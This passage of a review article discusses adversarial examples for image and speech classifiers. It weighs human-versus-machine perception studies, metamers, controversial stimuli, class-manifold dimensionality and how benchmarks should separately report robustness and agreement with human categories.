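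Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive format in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They altered the same photograph in two ways, for example towards "cat" and towards "truck", and showed people both versions side by side without a time limit. People had to say which looked more like a cat, although neither did. They chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The result shows that people are slightly sensitive to such patterns, but not that the patterns change what people would call the picture.

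An overly strict listening test can make people seem to understand less speech than they do. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described how to "mangle" a spoken command by removing features that a speech-recognition program doesn't use. The program still recognised the command, but people couldn't write it down, and the researchers reported that 0% of them had understood it. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) considered writing down every word an unreasonably hard test. A phone's owner who hears only "9-1-1" in a burst of noise, for example, has understood enough to be alarmed.

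Lepori and Firestone ran five experiments with commands they had mangled in the same way, recruiting 100 people for each. On average, 77% passed checks of their attention and audio equipment. In two experiments, people had to tell mangled speech from closely matched sounds that contained no speech. In two others, they had to give the last word of a familiar phrase, such as "It is no use crying over spilled ...", and in the fifth, the answer to a simple sum. People showed some understanding in all five. Lepori and Firestone recommend using such sensitive tests before concluding that a person perceives nothing in a signal.

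A sensitive test can also mislead, because thousands of forced-choice answers can reveal a preference too weak to affect anything people do outside the laboratory. Testing the same pictures with both free naming and forced choice would show whether an effect exists and whether it matters.

### Choices that favour machines

Machines' largest advantage is probably training. An ImageNet classifier has seen about 1,300 labelled examples of each class in the test, while most people have never had to tell one retriever from another. When ImageNet's organisers compared people with networks in 2015, one person practised on 500 images before labelling 1,500 others. With five guesses per image, he missed the right class 5.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, did worse than GoogLeNet, missing the right class 12.0% of the time on a smaller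 set.

Testers can give people practice similar to the model's training, or use classes that everybody knows. Elsayed and colleagues did the latter, merging fine-grained ImageNet classes into six broad ones because they didn't expect ordinary people to recognise breeds such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever.

Testers also sometimes keep only photographs that the networks already classify correctly, as Geirhos and colleagues did for the cue-conflict test. The networks then start with a perfect score, while people may not. Choosing the photographs without looking at the networks' or people's answers would remove this advantage. People also get tired, bored or careless. Zhou and Firestone dropped participants whose typical answer took less than a second, but such filters don't catch every lapse. Repeating some unaltered pictures during the test would show how many errors come from inattention.

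### Swapping the roles

One way to find out whether a verdict depends on the procedure is to swap the roles of people and machine. In the ordinary test, the attacker looks for a change δ that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y), while D_people(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

Here f is the classifier, y is the label that people gave, and D_people stands for a distance meant to be small when the change doesn't matter to people. In the swapped test, the attacker looks for a change that maximises

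L(g(x + δ), f(x)), while D_machine(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

Now g is the answer people give, the label is the classifier's answer to the original image, and D_machine is small when the change barely affects the classifier. If people pass the first test and fail the second, while the classifier does the reverse, neither test alone shows which is more robust.

The MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered to change what people read can serve as a partial swap. A full swap isn't possible because nobody can compute a gradient through a person. For each of the two choices of correct class, the table gives the score of the classifier with robustness certificates on the 100 digits altered automatically at a budget of 0.4.

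| Class counted as correct | Certified classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
| What people read in the altered digit | 63% | 100%, by definition |
| The original label | 96% | At most 63% |

The two rows give opposite results. The program's purpose may still be a reason to prefer one row over the other, but the first row isn't evidence that people are better at the task in a neutral sense, because the chosen standard guarantees them a perfect score.

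The mangled speech is a cleaner example because the correct answer is the command that somebody spoke, however people or the program perceive the altered signal. Carlini's group removed what the program ignores and kept what it uses, and the program recognised the command when people couldn't. Nobody would conclude that people can't really understand speech. By the same reasoning, a network's error on an image built around its own weaknesses doesn't prove that it can't really recognise objects.

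Even so, people and networks still differ. The mangling altered the sound so much that people heard noise, whereas a change that nobody can see is enough to make an undefended network misclassify the panda. When both face the same limit on changes to pixel values, which isn't defined by the perception of either, the known attacks do far more damage to such networks than to people. This is better evidence of a real difference than any comparison based on what people overlook, but it is limited because the attacks used on people were developed against networks.

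### What an adversarial example for people would have to do

Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos take a sceptical view of the likeness between people and networks. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), they conclude that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. A sceptic can fairly ask for an image that does to people what the altered panda did to a network. To match it, the image would have to meet four conditions:

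- The change is small by the standards of ordinary attacks.
- People have as much time as they like.
- They name the object themselves, without a short list of options.
- Most of them confidently give a particular wrong class.

None of the experiments on people described here meets all four conditions. Elsayed's pictures fooled people who saw them for a fraction of a second and could choose only two answers. The people in Zhou and Firestone's experiments weren't fooled, since most of them were trying to guess a machine's answer. Veerabadran's study meets the conditions on size and time and is the strongest evidence that people share some of the networks' sensitivity. But its participants only compared two pictures that both still looked like the original. Images made with adversarially trained networks shift people's answers much further, but they generally need larger changes.

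Meeting all four conditions would create a new problem, because an evaluator who uses human judgment to define the correct class couldn't count people's answers as mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues wrote that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of ground truth than human labels. If people called an altered cat a dog, the evaluator could define the correct class by the animal that was photographed, but would then have to judge the networks by the same standard.

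## Robustness and agreement with human categories

A classifier can have high robust accuracy even when its class boundaries differ from those of people. Some experiments suggest that adversarial training, as a side effect, brings a classifier's boundaries closer to human ones to a limited extent.

### Using robust networks to change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used neural networks to design image changes and tested them on people. The networks were four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they searched for a change that would make a network either stop giving the right class or give a particular wrong one. The 119 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and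 then chose among nine animal classes, such as dog, frog and crab.

Most of the results are for image changes of up to 30 in L2 distance. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers estimate that random noise of size 30 leaves people's answers unchanged. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each image, a change of 30 moves each value by about 20 steps out of 255, which people can see.

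Image changes designed with the ordinary network hardly affected people. Those designed with the network trained at a budget of 3 made people stop choosing the original class about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed the change at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target class, up to the same budget, had no such effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

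An alteration that changes a robust network's answer therefore tends to change people's answers in the same direction, which is good evidence of a link. The match isn't exact, since people needed a change about twice as large as a second copy of the network did. More robust training didn't always help either, since the network trained at a budget of 10 was somewhat less effective at disrupting people's answers than the one trained at 3.

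Gaziv and colleagues score people's answers against the original label, although many of these alterations may have changed the correct class. The budget of 30 is also ten times the one used in training, so the results are weak evidence about the small changes in a normal robustness test. They searched only for images on which the network changed its answer, so they could not find images on which the network kept its answer but people disagreed with it.

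### Images that a network treats as equal

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same to people as pure yellow light. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same internal values in a network as a natural image, although its pixels may be completely different.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the values in one layer of a network matched those for a photograph. All later layers then match too, so the network gives both images the same class. In each experiment, about 20 people looked at the metamers and chose from 16 classes. If the network ignores only differences that don't matter to people, people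 should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object as the one in the photograph.

For all ten ordinary networks in the main experiments, people's accuracy at recognising metamers fell towards chance when the images were generated from late layers, and many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on stylised photographs, which means a preference for texture can't explain these results.

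Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in every network the researchers tried it on. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. But metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than natural images.

Among 26 networks of all kinds, robustness correlated with the recognisability of the networks' metamers at 0.73. Most of this correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099), though 25 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One imitated the early visual cortex, and the other reduced aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling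 an image too coarsely. The second version's metamers were much easier to recognise.

Robustness and recognisability can come apart because they concern different sets of images. Take a photograph of a dog. Let H be the set of images that people can't tell from it, and M the set that the network can't tell from it. Then:

- The network is robust, in this sense, if it calls everything in H a dog.
- Its metamers are recognisable if people call everything in M a dog.

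A network can fully satisfy the first condition even if M contains images that look like static. Unlike invariance-based adversarial examples, these images can be far from the photograph in pixel distance, so a robustness test that limits pixel distance would exclude most of them.

Other networks also failed to recognise many of the metamers, and they tended to fail on the same ones as people. Each network seems to have its own blind spots. People might have individual blind spots too, but nobody can compute metamers for a person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that blind spots are unavoidable, because adversarial training and reducing aliasing both shrank them.

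Passing the test would not be enough to show that a network sees as people do. A program that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself.

### Setting classifiers against each other

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, found a way to compare classifiers with people without relying on an original label. A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two classifiers confidently give it different classes. Suppose that classifier A should see a 3 and classifier B a 7. Starting from noise, the researchers adjusted the image to raise the score

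min { p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) },

where p_A(3) is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 3. The score is high only if A detects a 3 and no 7 while B detects a 7 and no 3. At least one of them must then be wrong, whatever standard of correctness the evaluator prefers. If the image contains both digits or neither, both are wrong.

The researchers compared nine MNIST classifiers in all 36 possible pairs and selected 20 images for each pair. Thirty people rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present in each of these 720 images and 100 images of ordinary digits. They could give several digits a high rating, or none. The researchers then calculated how closely each classifier's probabilities followed these ratings.

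In the first experiment, a generative classifier best explained people's answers. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn only to map images to labels. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a given image. In the second experiment, on CIFAR-10, a hybrid of the two kinds did best. No classifier fully explained people's answers in either experiment.

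Adversarial training again helped somewhat. When Golan and colleagues paired a classifier adversarially trained with L2 perturbations with another discriminative classifier, traces of real digits appeared in the images, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained classifier. But Reznik and colleagues point out that when both classifiers in a pair were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image. Such images show that the classifiers are overconfident about meaningless patterns, but they are less useful for testing whether a classifier puts the boundary between cats and dogs where people do.

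### Robust ImageNet classifiers and human judgments

To get images that people could classify, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The generator produces a picture from a list of random numbers and a choice of class. The researchers let an evolutionary search vary 128 of these numbers and the mixture of two classes. In each round, it tried 22 candidates and moved towards those that best divided two classifiers. If the classifiers f and g should answer A and B, the search minimised

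−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

This search needs no gradients, so a defence that distorts gradients can't interfere with it.

The four classifiers were ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, all adversarially trained at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42% to 62%. The eight classes were four kinds of animal, such as lions and tailed frogs, and four kinds of vehicle, such as race cars and garbage trucks. The researchers obtained three images for each combination of the six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, for a total of 1,008 images.

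Sixty people each judged 168 images, and each image received ten judgments. Participants had no time limit. They chose between the two classes the classifiers were split between and said whether they were certain, hesitant or guessing. The table shows how often answers matched those of individual participants.

| Who answered | Images | Agreement with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
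| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Other participants | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

The figures in the first row must average about 50% because of the test's design, so that average does not show that participants were guessing. On each image, the two target classifiers prefer opposite labels and the participant must choose one of those labels, so each answer matches exactly one classifier. Since each classifier belongs to three of the six pairs, the four scores must average 50%, apart from small effects of averaging person by person. This would be true whether all four classifiers were close to human judgments in general or far from them.

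In the first row, no classifier beat the others. Reznik and colleagues ran a simulation in which one classifier's preferences matched the average person's. That classifier agreed with simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, even on images made to target it, while the other three would then have averaged about 38%. None of the real classifiers had a lead like this.

The same arithmetic applies to the images on which all ten participants agreed, so the classifiers' scores on these images, which ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%, again don't measure their general agreement with people. Still, on each image, one of the two classifiers preferred a class that all ten people had rejected.

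The 17 other classifiers give better evidence because they weren't used to make or select the images, so their average need not be 50%. Each agreed with participants between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time. Their average of 67.3% is 14 points below the agreement between participants (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0 points), and a little over halfway between guessing and that level. The classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with participants.

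Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between classifiers' agreement with human categories and their accuracy under attack, accuracy on unaltered photographs or size. With 17 classifiers, they could have detected only a fairly strong correlation.

The way the images were made and selected limits what can be concluded from these percentages. The images cover only eight classes and come from one generator, which received a blend of two classes for each image. An image might therefore show something of both classes, so that neither classifier's answer is clearly wrong, or it might resemble neither, though the test still requires choosing one. The researchers also kept the images on which robust classifiers disagreed most. Many of the 17 other classifiers have similar designs and may share the same weaknesses, so they would probably agree with people more often on ordinary photographs.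 The participants had an advantage because nobody searched for images on which people disagree.

The study also included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training raised or lowered agreement with people, only that agreement was well below the human level in robust classifiers. This is compatible with Gaziv's results, because a robust network can share some of the directions in which people's answers change and still place many category boundaries where people don't. Adversarial training controls the network's answers only near the training photographs.

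### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks are fragile because their classes contain far too many images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images x to which it gives that class with high confidence:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

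They then estimate the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its images vary. To draw a sample from the set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of the class passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how much the samples vary in each direction. If λⱼ is the variance in direction j, the participation ratio is

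(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If the variance is equal in 50 directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 50. If there are only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies in one of them. A second estimate of dimension uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It tends to be too low when the true dimension is large.

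For CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values, the estimates were as follows.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Ordinary network's class | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Most robust networks' classes | About 250 | At least 150 |

For ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's participation ratios were similarly large, even for a prompt of random letters.

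A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so an attacker can reach it with a small change. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a set shaped like an ellipsoid. If it has d dimensions in a space of D, the average squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, this distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that has them all. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did have lower-dimensional classes, and random points were further from them.

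Recognisable animals appeared only in samples from the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest participation ratios, such as dog (133) and deer (80). A network with 43% robust accuracy still produced images that looked like noise.

The figures of 10 and 20 for people are less trustworthy because they describe the photographs in the dataset, and no person judged any images to produce them. People would also confidently recognise drawings of cats, cats in unusual colours and photographs of cats covered in faint static. Since static can raise or lower each pixel value, the full set of images that people call cats extends at least a short distance in all 3,072 directions, so its dimension is 3,072 by a strict geometrical definition. The participation ratio can still be small because it gives little weight to directions with little variation, but then it measures the spread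 of a particular sample.

The sampling method also matters. The machine samples start as noise, and an ordinary network will classify noise as a cat after only a small change, so its samples keep most of the noise's variation, which the photographs never had. A fairer human estimate would start from the same noise and alter it until people saw a cat, but nobody has done this.

This may also explain part of the link with robustness. The input must change more before a robust network changes its answer, so less of the starting noise remains in the sample. The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, because they typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%. The set the researchers measured therefore leaves out many photographs that these networks classify correctly.

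Even if the human estimate is wrong, networks give confident labels to huge numbers of images in which people see nothing. But the claim that people's categories have about 20 dimensions depends on that estimate, as does any precise figure for the gap between people and networks. The correlation between dimension and robustness also doesn't prove that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, because adversarial training could change both.

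### Generative and discriminative training

Golan's generative classifier matched people best on MNIST, but it differed from its rivals in design as well as in training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) kept the design and data fixed within each benchmark and varied only the balance between the two kinds of training. Its networks are joint energy-based models, the same kind as the hybrid that won Golan's CIFAR-10 experiment. They use their ordinary output values to estimate both how likely an image is and which class it belongs to:

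log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

Discriminative training raises the first term on the right, and generative training raises the second. Rescaling the generative term keeps either term from dominating, and a weight α then sets the balance, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training.

The researchers trained networks at 11 values of α and compared them with people on six tasks. Networks trained at intermediate values matched people most closely on every task. The best value was about 0.3 for finding the parts of a picture that people consider informative, about 0.8 for reproducing the spread of human answers in CIFAR10H, and around 0.5 or 0.6 for image similarity, gloss, errors on distorted photographs and cue-conflict images.

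Part of this result is unsurprising, because most of the tasks require assigning classes, which a purely generative network here never learns to do. The researchers call that network's shape-bias scores unreliable and leave them out of one analysis. The advantage over purely discriminative training is more informative, but the best balance of generative and discriminative training varied between tasks. On distorted photographs, the errors of large image generators such as Imagen were still more like people's than those of any network in the study.

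None of the six tasks involved adversarial attacks, so the results measure agreement with people, not adversarial robustness. Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative training could guide a classifier in regions where adversarial training does not. Nobody has yet tested whether generative training brings the boundaries between ImageNet classes closer to the ones people draw.

### Reporting the two properties separately

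A benchmark that reports only robust accuracy can't support a claim about human-like categories, and a single combined score would hide which property had improved. To keep them apart, a benchmark would have to report:

- robust accuracy, with the budget and the rule that supplies the correct class;
- the classifier's agreement with individual people on a common set of images, next to people's agreement with each other;
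- separate results for images made to target that classifier and images made without it;
- the same measurements for an ordinary classifier of the same design, to show what adversarial training changed;
- how often people answer "none of these", and what the classifier does with those images.

The images used to measure agreement with human categories should include some outside the perturbation budget, which robust accuracy does not cover. Inside the budget, the benchmark should separate altered images that people still assign to the original class from those they now assign to another. For the second group, a model must give the original class to score well on robust accuracy but the new class to score well on agreement.
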